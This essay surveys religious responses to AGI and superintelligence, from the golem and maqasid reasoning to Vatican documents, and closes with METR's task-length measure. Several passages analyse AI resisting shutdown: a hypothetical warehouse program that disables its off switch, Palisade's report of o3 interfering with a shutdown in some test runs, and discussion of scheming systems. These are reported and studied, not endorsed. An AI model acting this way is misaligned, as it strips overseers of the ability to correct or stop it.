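The Archbishop of Canterbury, Justin Welby, signed the Rome Call in April 2024. His signature could not commit the Anglican Communion, because its member churches govern themselves. The most interesting Anglican exchange on AGI is between individuals. Kawuki Mukasa compared future AI to humanity's offspring in a Toronto church newspaper and asked Christians to look beyond the human horizon. Scott McLaren, a lay academic, replied in The Anglican that the comparison assumes the machines would be alive, which remains conjecture.

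McLaren worried less about people mistreating machines than about people coming to see themselves as expendable. He argued that Christ died for human beings, and that God's bond with them does not end if something more intelligent comes along. This resembles Foerst's view that human dignity rests on a promise. McLaren also wrote that "reflection should follow what is real, not what is imagined". This is a Christian version of Nordmann's objection to speculative ethics, and it has the same drawback, because a church that waits for superintelligence to become real before reflecting on it is choosing to respond late.

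Individual Orthodox bishops and theologians have spoken about AI, but no council of all the Orthodox churches has considered AGI, and one would be hard to arrange. Their last attempt at a general council, in Crete in 2016, followed 55 years of preparation, and four of the fourteen self-governing churches stayed away.

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has a more centralised leadership, and one of its twelve apostles has mentioned both AGI and superintelligence. In *Faith, Respect, and Moral Compass in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a talk given in Rome on 21 October 2025, Gong (2025) said that even if people achieve them, "God is God. AI is not and cannot be God." Other Christians would agree, but Gong draws his argument from Latter-day Saint scripture, which teaches that intelligence, meaning "the light of truth", "was not created or made". On this view, engineers can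 build a machine that outperforms people, but they cannot create intelligence in the sense that matters to God.

Gerrit Gong said that he alone was responsible for the views in his address, so it is not official doctrine. He spent much of it proposing a public test of how accurately and respectfully AI models describe religions. In 2024 he had helped introduce principles for the church's own use of AI. Like the rules for Vatican City, they apply to the institution's staff, not to AI companies.

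### The golem as a Jewish precedent

Jewish scholars discussed artificial people long before computers existed. In the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, gets no reply and tells him to return to dust. Later writers called such a creature a golem. In the early eighteenth century, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi concluded that a golem could not be one of the ten men that Jewish law requires for communal prayer. He reasoned that Zeira would have committed murder if the creature had been a person, and that he would not have destroyed it if it had been fit to join in prayer.

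How far this precedent extends to AI depends on why the golem was not a person. One reason is that it could not speak, since many rabbis treated speech as the mark of a human soul. A chatbot would pass the test that Rava's creature failed. However, Ashkenazi also relied on a verse in Genesis about bloodshed, which he read as protecting only a human being formed inside another. By that standard, no machine could be a person, however well it talked. A rabbi who cites the golem today has to choose between these reasons, because they lead to different conclusions about a machine that can talk.

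The legend also includes a problem of control. Ashkenazi's son, Jacob Emden, recorded a family story about their ancestor Elijah of Chelm, whose golem kept growing until Elijah feared it would destroy the world. He tore away the divine name that gave it life, and it scratched his face as it collapsed. The better-known Prague golem story is largely a nineteenth-century literary creation, as *Image and Artifact*, a Protestant statement of unknown authorship, points out. If anything, the legend understates the difficulty of control, because Elijah's golem had no wish to stop him from shutting it down, while Bostrom's superintelligence would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

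Jewish thinkers compared computers to the golem early on. In 1965, the year of Good's paper, the historian Gershom Scholem named a new computer at Israel's Weizmann Institute after the golem and asked it to "develop peacefully" and not "destroy the world". A year later, the computer scientist and rabbi Azriel Rosenfeld published an article on religion and robots in an Orthodox Jewish journal.

More recent rabbinic work deals mainly with responsibility. In 2019 the law committee of Conservative Judaism, a movement strongest in North America, approved a ruling by Rabbi Daniel Nevins on autonomous machines. Nevins argued that people remain responsible for what their machines do, and that a machine cannot perform a religious duty for them. The committee's rulings guide the movement's rabbis, who still decide for their own congregations.

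The rabbis of Skver, a Hasidic community based in New York State, made a far stricter decision. In April 2023, within five months of ChatGPT's release, they forbade their followers to use AI at all. They were able to impose a binding rule faster than any parliament because members already accepted their authority over technology, including limits on internet use. The ban protects the community's way of life but does not stop other people from building a superintelligence.

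### The Jewish-Christian red line

Jewish and Christian leaders went further in October 2025, when they signed a joint statement at a summit in Rome hosted by the American Security Foundation. Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) dates the signing to 22 October, though other reports say the 23rd. The signatories included Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, Rabbi David Bashevkin and the Israeli philosopher Micah Goodman. The statement's five principles are accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity together with the common good.

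They also drew a "collective moral red line" against building a superintelligence before people agree that it is safe and controllable and that the public wants it, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published the same day, sets almost identical conditions. This is probably no coincidence, because Johnnie Moore, who signed in Rome, had also written the letter that the Future of Life Institute promoted in May.

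The signatories urge caution on religious grounds because people bear God's image and are responsible for what they create. However, they seem to apply two standards. The red line would allow a superintelligence once people agree that it is safe and want it. But they describe superintelligence as AI that "moves beyond tools", and add that AI can serve humanity only "by remaining a tool for humans". If that is right, a superintelligence would be unacceptable even if people agreed that it was safe and wanted it. Supporters of either a conditional or a permanent government ban can therefore quote the statement.

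The red line is an official position only in a loose sense. The signatories lead organisations with millions of members, but no synod or rabbinical court voted on it. Kim was still making the case for the statement nine months later, when he wrote "We must shape AI before it shapes us" in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, an opinion piece for the *Wall Street Journal* (Kim, 2026).

### Islamic reasoning from the purposes of the law

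Muslim scholars who write about AI often begin with the maqasid, the purposes of Islamic law. Al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, listed five things the law protects: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. The method suits new technologies because a jurist can ask which purposes a system serves and which it endangers, without having to find a text about computers. A program that diagnoses cancer protects life. One that spreads convincing lies damages the intellect, and one that leaks medical records may damage several at once.

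The method supports caution about superintelligence. Jurists generally rank life above property, and a well-known legal maxim gives averting harm priority over gaining benefits, so a company's profits could not justify a serious risk of extinction. This is close to Jonas's preference for the bad prognosis, but unlike Jonas, Islamic jurists ask how likely the harm is when they forbid an otherwise lawful act because it leads to harm. Al-Qarafi observed in the thirteenth century that nobody bans growing grapes because someone might make wine from them, but everyone forbids digging a well where people are bound to fall in.

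The main question is whether building a superintelligence is more like planting a vineyard or digging the well. Jurists cannot settle this from their own sources and would traditionally turn to experts. Because the experts disagree, the ruling would depend on which of them the jurist believed, or on whether the size of the harm can make up for doubt about its likelihood.

Muslim scholars also disagree about what counts as a benefit. In 2023 the legal scholar Ezieddin Elmahjub described two ways to understand maslaha, the good that the law aims at. The first is based on welfare and would favour developing AI that leaves people better off overall. The second is based on duties that welfare cannot override. A superintelligence that cured every disease but left nobody free to make moral choices might be acceptable under the first view but not the second.

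Elmahjub's work, like most Islamic scholarship on AI, deals mainly with problems such as privacy and fairness. Sustained Islamic work on whether it is permissible to build a superintelligence is much harder to find. Official bodies have also started to respond. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed the Rome Call in January 2023, and in May 2025 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists from Muslim-majority countries, considered the rules and ethics of AI at a meeting in Doha. Jones mentions a coalition of Muslim and Christian leaders in Nigeria that wants religious bodies to have a say in the ethics of AI.

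### Buddhist and Hindu accounts of intelligence

Buddhists considered thinking machines early, and with less alarm than most Christians. The Japanese engineer Masahiro Mori argued in 1974 that robots share in the buddha-nature, the capacity for awakening. In a 1987 dialogue with scientists, the Dalai Lama did not rule out that a computer could one day become the physical basis for a stream of consciousness. Many Buddhists deny that people have a permanent soul, so they do not need to explain why a machine lacks one.

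The most fully worked Buddhist proposal on advanced AI appeared in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. In a paper on biology, Buddhism and AI, the Buddhist scholar Thomas Doctor, the biologist Michael Levin and three colleagues argued that care drives intelligence. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Every living system tries to reduce stress, meaning the gap between how things are and how they need to be for it.
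2. Systems differ in how far their care extends in space and time. A bacterium responds to the sugar around it, while a person can worry about the climate a century from now.
3. A system that cares about more has to notice and solve more problems, so its intelligence grows with its care.
4. A bodhisattva, in Buddhist teaching, vows to relieve the suffering of all beings, and so takes on a task without limit. A commitment of this kind would therefore give an AI system an unlimited reason to grow in intelligence.

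If this is correct, developers should try to widen what a system cares about instead of just making it more capable. The proposal conflicts with Bostrom's view that intelligence and goals are independent. Bostrom could reply that his paperclip maker also tracks the whole planet, so it would have wide care if care means only the range of a system's goals. The compassion comes from the vow rather than the range, and nobody knows how to make a machine take a vow sincerely. Even sincere compassion could go wrong, since a machine determined to end suffering might kill the beings who suffer. Buddhist ethics forbids killing, so developers would have to build in the precepts as well as the vow.

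Doctor and his colleagues speak only for themselves, and no Buddhist institution has adopted their proposal. Jones also mentions a group called Engaged Buddhists for Responsible AI. Buddhism has no worldwide authority that could turn such work into an official position.

Samkhya, one of the oldest schools of Hindu philosophy, separates intellect from awareness. It holds that intellect belongs to nature, along with the body and the senses, and that only awareness is the true self. Advaita Vedanta, a later and more influential school, makes a similar distinction. A machine with an intellect greater than any person's would therefore not undermine this view of human beings, which does not base their value on intellect. The computer scientist Subhash Kak has drawn on Vedanta to argue that machines will not become conscious.

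The theory does not cover whether such a machine would be safe, but a popular Hindu story is more relevant to that question. The god Shiva grants the demon Bhasmasura the power to turn anyone to ashes by touching their head, and the demon promptly tries it on Shiva. Shiva cannot take the gift back, and Vishnu saves him by tricking Bhasmasura into touching his own head. Few developers would want to depend on such a rescue, and the story, like Wiener's tales of sorcery, warns against granting a power before deciding how to withdraw it.

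Hindu and Buddhist representatives were among those who signed the Rome Call in Hiroshima in July 2024. Of the large traditions, Hinduism has the smallest published literature on superintelligence, at least in English.

### How authority affects speed

The Southern Baptists passed a resolution on AI in 2023, well before the Vatican published its doctrinal note on AI in January 2025, even though the Catholic Church has a central authority. Southern Baptist resolutions are not binding, and delegates can pass a better one the next year. Popes and their officials move more carefully because Catholics will have to live with the result for much longer.

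| How the text comes about | Example | Time | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbis of one community decide | Skver ban on AI, 2023 | Five months after ChatGPT | Their followers |
| Staff draft it and leaders endorse it | Evangelical statement, 2019 | Nine months of work | Nobody |
| Invited leaders draft it together | Brentwood Statement, 2026 | 59 days from meeting to release | Nobody |
| Delegates vote | Southern Baptist resolutions | One chance a year | Nobody |
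| Bishops from many countries confer | Anglicans' Lambeth Conference | Roughly every ten years | Nobody |

The nine-month figure comes from Evangel Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Only the Skver rabbis responded both quickly and with binding force, and they govern a small community whose members already largely agree. Larger bodies usually have to give up either speed or authority.

Traditions without a central authority can notice and analyze an issue very early, because a scholar such as Rosenfeld or Mori needs nobody's permission to publish. But they may never reach an official position. A government that wanted to know what Judaism or Hinduism teaches about superintelligence would receive many answers and have no way to choose between them. One advantage is that a scholar's mistake does not commit everyone else. If Mori was wrong about robots, other Buddhists can ignore him,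 whereas a pope's successors would find it awkward to correct an error in his encyclical.

Authority also affects which subjects a community takes up. Southern Baptist messengers and the Brentwood drafters did not mention AGI, while the people who did, in the letter to Trump and the Rome statement, signed for themselves. Members of a denomination can agree that a pastor should write his own sermons, but they are much less likely to agree on whether a machine could take over the world. A committee that wants its resolution to pass therefore has good reason to leave that question out.

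## Can a theology that denies machines understanding still address superintelligence?

Disagreement is one reason religious bodies say little about superintelligence. Another is that many theologians believe no machine understands anything, and that a machine without understanding is only a tool. On this view, the important moral questions concern the people who make and use the tool, whatever it can do. Whether this argument justifies leaving superintelligence aside depends on how much it proves.

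### The tool argument

The fullest official version is in the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), the doctrinal note on AI that preceded Leo XIV's encyclical. Its reasoning, spread over about fifty paragraphs, is roughly this:

1. Human intelligence belongs to the whole person. It works through a living body, grows through experience and relationships, and seeks truth and goodness.
2. An AI system has no living body, soul or conscience. It computes its outputs from data.
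3. Therefore it can imitate the products of human intelligence, but it does not understand them.
4. Only someone who chooses freely and can listen to conscience is a moral agent.
5. Therefore an AI system is not a moral agent. It is a tool, and the people who design and use it are responsible for what it does.

Leo XIV repeats the third step in a passage from paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, quoted in *Technology and Theology, as Artificial Intelligence Comes of Age* (Amo Usanos and Farrugia, 2026). He writes that AI systems "do not understand what they produce" because they lack the emotional, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom. He describes their learning as "a form of statistical adaptation" that can be very effective but involves no inner growth.

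The first premise draws on Thomas Aquinas, who distinguished *ratio*, which reasons step by step, from *intellectus*, which grasps a truth inwardly. The Vatican departments think human intelligence needs both. Their example is an artisan who sees in raw material a form that other people miss.

The second premise is less secure. The departments write that AI lacks a physical body, but engineers already put AI models into robots with cameras and touch sensors. The premise is easier to defend if "body" means a living body, which grows, feels hunger and dies. The departments also write that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves open whether it could later.

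The third step has a well-known secular defence. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the person answers by looking up the symbols and copying out the replies the rulebook gives. The people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that following rules for symbols is not enough for understanding. His critics reply that the whole system, person and rulebook together, might understand Chinese even if the person does not, and philosophers have not settled the dispute.

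The room in Searle's Chinese room argument answers every question as well as a Chinese speaker would. If his argument works, it shows that a system can perform perfectly without understanding anything. A theologian who relies on it therefore cannot also argue that a lack of understanding will keep machines from matching or surpassing people.

### What follows from the argument

If the premises are true, a machine does not bear the image of God and cannot be guilty of anything, so a company cannot excuse itself by blaming its software. It also follows that a lonely person who gets comforting messages from a chatbot is not receiving empathy, however much the messages help.

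The argument also implies that human worth doesn't depend on comparison with machines. The Vatican departments reject valuing people by their abilities, a standard by which everyone would be worth less after a superintelligence arrived. They say that dignity remains intact in an unborn child, an unconscious patient or an old person who is suffering, so it would also remain intact in a mathematician whom a machine had outperformed.

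A machine that understands nothing might still outperform people or escape their control. "Tool" can mean something that is not a person or something that does what its user wants, and the argument shows only that machines are tools in the first sense. An influenza virus has no body of its own, no soul and no conscience, and it understands nothing, yet new strains regularly evade the vaccines that scientists design against them.

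The departments come close to making this distinction themselves. In paragraph 45 they write that as AI models learn more independently, people's ability to control them "may effectively diminish". They ask how to ensure that such systems work for people's good, then return to the responsibilities of developers and users. In paragraph 102 they call the theoretical risks of AI less pressing than misuse by people with bad intentions, because AI, "like any tool", extends human power.

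They may have been right about the priorities in January 2025. But that is a judgement about likelihood, and it needs evidence about what AI systems can do and how well developers can control them, which a machine's lack of a soul does not provide.

### A planner with no inner life

The Romanian Orthodox theologian Marius Dorobantu had played Go for most of his life when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, in March 2016. In *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Dorobantu (2022) describes the news as "shattering". Go has more possible games than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a computer cannot win by calculating every line of play. Go masters often explain a move by saying it felt right or looked beautiful. Dorobantu thinks a good player also needs patience, humility and courage, and that greedy play usually loses.

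As far as anyone can tell, AlphaGo used none of these. Its engineers first trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players to predict which moves a person would probably make. The program then played against versions of itself and adjusted the network to favour moves that led to wins. A second network learned to estimate who would win from any position. During a match, AlphaGo used the first network to pick promising moves, looked ahead along those lines, and used the second to help judge the resulting positions. In the second game against Lee, it played a move that it estimated a human player would choose about once in 10,000 times. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game, and the program won the match four games to one.

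AlphaGo posed no danger because its plans concerned only stones on a board. The same kind of planning can be dangerous when the plans include the machine's own off switch. For example, a program that runs a warehouse might have the goal of packing as many boxes as possible in a ten-hour day. It packs 100 boxes an hour, and there is an even chance that the staff will switch it off after five hours.

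- If the program leaves the switch alone, it will pack either 1,000 boxes or 500, which makes an average of 750.
- If it spends the first hour disabling the switch, it will pack 900.

Unless its designers have given it a reason not to, a program that only compares the two totals will disable the switch, even though it does not fear death or want freedom. Bostrom's argument that a capable system will tend to resist correction therefore needs no premise about consciousness, and the tool argument cannot refute it. The Vatican departments point out that AI systems ultimately pursue goals that people have assigned to them, but this is also true of the warehouse program that disables its switch.

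Something similar has happened in tests. In May 2025 the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of mathematics problems, warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished, and told it to allow the shutdown. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 interfered with the shutdown program and continued working. The situation was artificial and the model could do no harm. Palisade suspected that training had rewarded the model more for solving problems than for following instructions, which would explain the behavior without assuming that the model has an inner life.

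### Turing's reply to the theological objection

Alan Turing discussed a precursor of the tool argument in the 1950 paper where he proposed the Turing test. According to what he called the theological objection, thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to every man and woman but not to animals or machines, so no animal or machine can think.

Turing rejected the whole argument but tried to answer it in theological terms. He thought it restricted God's omnipotence, since God could surely give an elephant a soul, perhaps after a mutation had given it a suitable brain. The same could apply to a machine. Its builders, like parents, would only be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates", not usurping God's power to create them. Turing added that theologians had once quoted the Bible against Copernicus, and that this had seemed much more convincing before people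 had the knowledge to reject it.

The reply about omnipotence shows that God could give a machine a soul, but not that he ever would. Catholics can also object to the image of a machine as a mansion for a soul. In the account that the Vatican departments take from Aquinas, soul and body form a single nature, so a machine could not acquire a soul merely by having enough computing power. The paper *God, souls, and Turing* argues that the theological objection is considerably stronger than Turing and most later readers have assumed.

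Even a successful defence of the theological objection would settle only questions about souls and thought. Turing's test, and his 1951 warning that machines might take control, concern what machines do. He also suspected that the objection was popular because people like to believe they are superior to the rest of creation, and so in no danger of losing their commanding position. Their motives don't refute the objection, but the inference from superiority to safety is a bad one, because human beings could be worth more than any machine and still lose control of one.

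### Three readings of the image of God

In 2002, Noreen Herzfeld distinguished between reading the image of God as a capacity, as a role and as a relationship. Dorobantu asks what would happen to each reading if machines reached human-level ability.

On the first reading, people bear God's image because they have some special capacity, usually reason. According to the Christian Century's review of Herzfeld's book, this view holds that reason makes people self-aware and able to look beyond themselves. Dorobantu writes that few theologians still hold it, because biologists since Darwin have found the beginnings of most human mental abilities in other animals. A machine that reasoned as well as people would be a further problem for the view. A defender could answer that reason includes *intellectus*, the inward grasp of truth, as well as the ability to solve problems. That would exclude the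 machine, but no test of its performance could show whether the defender was right.

The second reading identifies the image of God with the role of governing the earth on God's behalf. In the ancient Near East, a king was the image of a god because he exercised the god's authority. Dorobantu thinks a superintelligence might govern better than people, who have created factory farming and warmed the climate. But he argues that the human role is also priestly. The Romanian theologian Dumitru Stăniloae taught that people are meant to raise the world towards a meeting with God, and Dorobantu doubts that a machine could do this by administering the world efficiently.

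A supporter of this reading could also point out that an ambassador does not lose the post when someone more capable appears, because the appointment depends on the government that made it. Either reply preserves the belief that God chose human beings, but a legislator would still need to know whether people may hand the practical work of government to a machine.

In the third reading, the image of God lies in people's relationships with God and one another. A machine that could only imitate conversation would not threaten this reading, but Dorobantu admits that nobody can explain why people are conscious, and he thinks it unwise to declare that machines never will be. He argues instead from human vulnerability, saying that people form deep relationships because they are mortal, incomplete and in need of each other. In Christian belief, God accepted the same condition by becoming human and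 dying on the cross. An artificial being with copies of itself on many computers would risk almost nothing, so Dorobantu doubts that it could love as people do.

The copies that might make the machine a poor friend would also make it very hard to switch off, which matters to anyone worried about control.

Dorobantu also expects a human-level machine to be coldly rational. That description fits a chess program better than a language model, which learns from human writing, including love letters and quarrels. In *Human-Level, but Non-Humanlike* (2022), Dorobantu used the tasks AI was then struggling with as evidence about what makes humans distinctive. That evidence weakens whenever a new model succeeds at one of those tasks.

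Amo Usanos and Farrugia report that he warns against a new "theology of the gaps", which would place the image of God in whatever machines cannot yet do. He also describes a fourth reading, in which the image lies in the future that God intends for humanity. No achievement by a machine could count against that reading, but it would give a regulator little help in deciding which machines to allow.

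### Peters on intelligence and virtue

The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters thinks AI developers have overlooked the connection between intelligence and selfhood. In *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity* (2025), he lists seven marks of natural intelligence: interiority, intentionality, communication, adaptation, problem-solving, self-reflection and judgement. He regards a self that sets its own goals and acts on them as essential, so in his view calculation without a self is not yet intelligence, however fast it is.

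He applies the same condition to virtue. Braden Molhoek, a colleague in Berkeley who studies AI and virtue, argues that only a self can pursue the good. A machine without a self could give excellent moral advice and still have no virtue. Such a machine might still help a person deliberate better, and Molhoek imagines brain implants that do this.

Peters's definition may be right about the ordinary meaning of "intelligence", but it does not limit what a machine can do. He wrote in 2025 that large language models only complete sentences using statistics. Sixteen months later, one helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If a superintelligence did not meet his definition, it would need another name, but governments would still have to decide whether anyone may build it.

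He comes closer to that problem when he discusses alignment, which means making a system's aims and behaviour accord with what people intend or value. He distinguishes outer alignment, which means choosing a reward that captures what people want, from inner alignment, which means ensuring that the trained system pursues that aim even in unfamiliar situations. He wonders whether a system that schemed against its makers would show moral intelligence. Such scheming need not involve moral intelligence, because the warehouse program deprives its staff of control without any moral reasoning.

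Peters also describes a dilemma. If governments restrict AI to being a tool, nobody may ever learn whether a machine could become a self. If developers create such a self, the people who keep it under control might be enslaving someone who deserves dignity. He asks whether people can live with not knowing.

Not knowing seems tolerable. People who decline to build such a machine do not wrong it, because it never exists, but people who build and then control one might. The dilemma is therefore a reason for restraint even for those who believe machines could one day be persons.

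"AI is a tool" can be a description or a demand. The Vatican departments describe AI as a tool by nature. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and the evangelical letter to Trump both demand that developers build tools rather than autonomous machines more intelligent than people. That demand would be pointless if every machine were certain to remain a tool, in the sense of doing what its users want.

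Religious thinkers disagree about what machines could become. Peters cites the Sikh writer Hardev Singh Virk, who holds that God gave consciousness only to humans, and the South Korean theologian Daekyung Jung, who speculates that a machine aware of its own limits might turn to religion. Peters also quotes Dorobantu, who holds that if machines could become authentic selves, Christians would have "no theological reason" to deny them the treatment they deserved. A Christian can therefore take superintelligence seriously without first deciding whether it would understand anything.

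### The idolatry argument

The biblical prophets mocked idols for being lifeless. They described a craftsman who cuts down a tree, burns half of it to cook his dinner and bows down to the other half. But they still considered idols dangerous, because people trusted and obeyed them. This makes idolatry a useful concept for thinking about superintelligence, since the argument holds even if the machine understands nothing.

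The Vatican departments add that humanity "becomes enslaved to its own work" by worshipping its own product. A few people have taken the idea of worship literally. In 2017 *Wired* reported that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had founded a church, Way of the Future, to promote a godhead based on AI. He closed it a few years later.

Obedience is a more realistic concern than worship. Bostrom thought a superintelligence might operate as an oracle that answers questions, a genie that carries out commands, or a sovereign that governs the world in pursuit of long-range aims. Dorobantu sees an "eerie resemblance" between these roles and those that monotheists ascribe to God. He expects people to hand over power willingly and gradually because the systems are competent and convenient. Algorithms already help decide what people read, how much they can borrow and which medical treatment they receive.

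The idolatry argument gives people a reason to resist at each of these steps, even when the machine's advice is good. If a government always did what its oracle recommended, the oracle would rule in practice, whatever the constitution said. However, an idol's power comes entirely from its worshippers' belief. A superintelligence that controlled a country's power stations would not lose control of them just because people stopped believing in it.

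The Swiss theologian Karl Barth's concept of "masterless powers" fits this case better, because it allows for a human product that people no longer control. As Amo Usanos and Farrugia explain, Barth counted technology among these powers, which acquire something like independence and impose themselves on humanity. He was not describing intelligent machines, and he did not think such powers had minds. He also considered ethical regulation insufficient, because he traced the problem to sin.

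### Religious forms in secular predictions

Scholars of religion have found that secular writers on superintelligence often borrow religious forms. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci found that popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses: dissatisfaction with the present world, a transformation coming soon, and a new world in which the saved have better bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expect technological progress, rather than God, to bring this transformation, with people escaping death by copying their minds into machines. Geraci also argued that such promises help researchers win prestige and funding.

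The anthropologist Beth Singler has found similar forms among internet users. People whose posts or videos reach a large audience sometimes say they have been "blessed by the algorithm". Singler has also studied Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from 2010 about a future superintelligence that punishes everyone who knew it might exist and did not help create it. It resembles Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that believing in God is prudent because the possible reward is infinite. Some people who took the basilisk seriously considered themselves strict rationalists.

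These findings are a reason to examine the predictions carefully, since people may believe in a technological paradise because they want one. The findings do not show that the predictions are false. A warning about an approaching asteroid would also describe the end of the world and urge people to act in time, and astronomers would still have to check the orbit. Likewise, the chance of an intelligence explosion depends on how much each generation of machines improves on the last, not on whether the prediction resembles the Book of Revelation.

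The findings strengthen the case for involving theologians. People who have studied two thousand years of failed predictions of the end of the world, and what happened to the groups that believed them, have useful knowledge that most engineers lack.

### Delio's critique

In a column for Global Sisters Report, Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, writes that "the AI train departed decades ago" and that the Catholic Church was not on board. She believes the Church's basic mistake is its outdated account of the human being, rather than a confusion about tools. In her view, that account treats human nature as fixed and divides intelligence too sharply into human and artificial.

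Delio follows Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who understood evolution as a movement towards greater consciousness and unity. In her view, God comes to fulfilment through this process rather than being complete and separate from it, and technology is part of the process. She cites the biologist Lynn Margulis, who regarded the shells of clams and snails as a kind of technology. The Church asks how to protect human dignity from AI, but Delio would rather ask how AI takes part in the process by which matter, consciousness and love become more complex and united.

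Her critics could first dispute that Catholic teaching is static. Amo Usanos and Farrugia point out that early Christian writers distinguished "image" from "likeness" and joined the two in a dynamic account of the person. The Second Vatican Council taught in 1965 that people develop themselves through their work, and Leo XIV writes in paragraph 111 of his encyclical that innovation can be a way to participate in God's creation. A Catholic can accept all this and still hold that a machine is not a person.

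The two theologians also agree with part of her complaint. They think the Church has treated technology too much as an object ready for use. The philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty observed that a blind man perceives the world through his stick and stops noticing the stick. Amo Usanos and Farrugia argue that AI goes further than the stick, because a recommendation system has already narrowed what people might look for before they decide anything. Such a system influences its users' purposes as well as serving them, so even present-day AI is not a tool in the simplest sense.

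A second reply is that evolution describes what happens and does not show whether it is good. More than 99 per cent of the species that have ever lived are extinct, and if machines replaced human beings, that too could count as a stage of evolution. Delio wants ethical frameworks, and love and unity could serve as her standard, but she would have to defend that standard on grounds other than evolution. Dorobantu makes a related objection to Kurzweil and the scientist James Lovelock, who expected humanity to create machines that would fill the universe with intelligence. He argues that information is not the same as spirit, and that spreading it through the universe would be pointless without love.

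Delio also says little about control. She hopes for "genuine human-AI collaboration", but collaboration requires a machine that cooperates, and whether developers can build one is the main question about superintelligence. Delio has a dynamic view of human nature and still neglects this question, which suggests that a static view is not the main reason the Church neglects it.

### A delay of time or of concepts?

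The evangelical writer Russell Moore once set his students an exam question about a situation generations in the future, to see how they would reason without ready-made slogans. Many dismissed it as science fiction. In Christianity Today (2025), Moore writes that "the church is not ready" for AI, and that the root of the problem is not a failure to understand what a chatbot is.

Lack of time alone does not seem to explain theologians' weak treatment of control, since the official Catholic texts show little improvement. AI systems became much more capable in the sixteen months between the Vatican's note and the encyclical. Yet Leo repeated the claim that machines do not understand and added little about machines that nobody can control, although the note had already acknowledged that control might diminish.

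Dorobantu's article is stronger evidence, because he was neither late nor badly informed. In 2022 he summarised Bostrom's case and found it quite convincing that any attempt to contain a superintelligence would ultimately fail. He mentioned the risk to human survival in half a sentence, then devoted the rest of the article to whether human beings would still be special. That is a reasonable question for a theologian, but it is odd to put it first if a superintelligence might cause human extinction.

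Theologians have therefore been slow to address superintelligence mainly because of the concepts they use. Some details are out of date only because time has passed, such as the note's description of AGI as hypothetical. But even theologians who knew about the problem of control kept returning to human distinctiveness, because they had inherited a long debate about what separates people from animals and extended it to machines. Animals had never threatened to outthink people, so that debate had not needed to distinguish a creature's understanding from its power.

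In James Moor's terms, this is a conceptual vacuum, though a smaller one than Delio believes. The Church could fill it without adopting her view of God or deciding whether machines can be conscious. Paolo Benanti's conditions for building a superintelligence require neither. A future Vatican document could keep paragraph 99 unchanged and add that a machine that understands nothing may still be too dangerous to build.

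## How large is the gap, and is it closing?

Even a theologian with the right concepts needs time to apply them, and AI systems improve in the meantime. Researchers have measured how fast the systems improve, using the length of tasks they can complete, and how much scholars publish on religion and AI. Legislatures record when they pass laws. These measures have no common unit, so they can't give the size of the gap, but they can show whether a particular response came before or after a particular development, and by how long.

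### How METR measures time horizons

METR reports the ability of AI models as a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the measure because ordinary test scores did not make clear what a system could do in the real world. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

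1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A computer can mark every task.
2. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less than usual.
3. An AI system attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
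4. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the length of the task. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

The curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the system has an 80 per cent chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour one.

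The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the task takes a person, and AI systems usually finish several times faster. A system's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

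In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The longest was then about 50 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That July, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggested that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024. In November 2026, after adding much longer tasks, Kinniment and colleagues estimated it at about 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month rate. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

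### How far to trust the measure

The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

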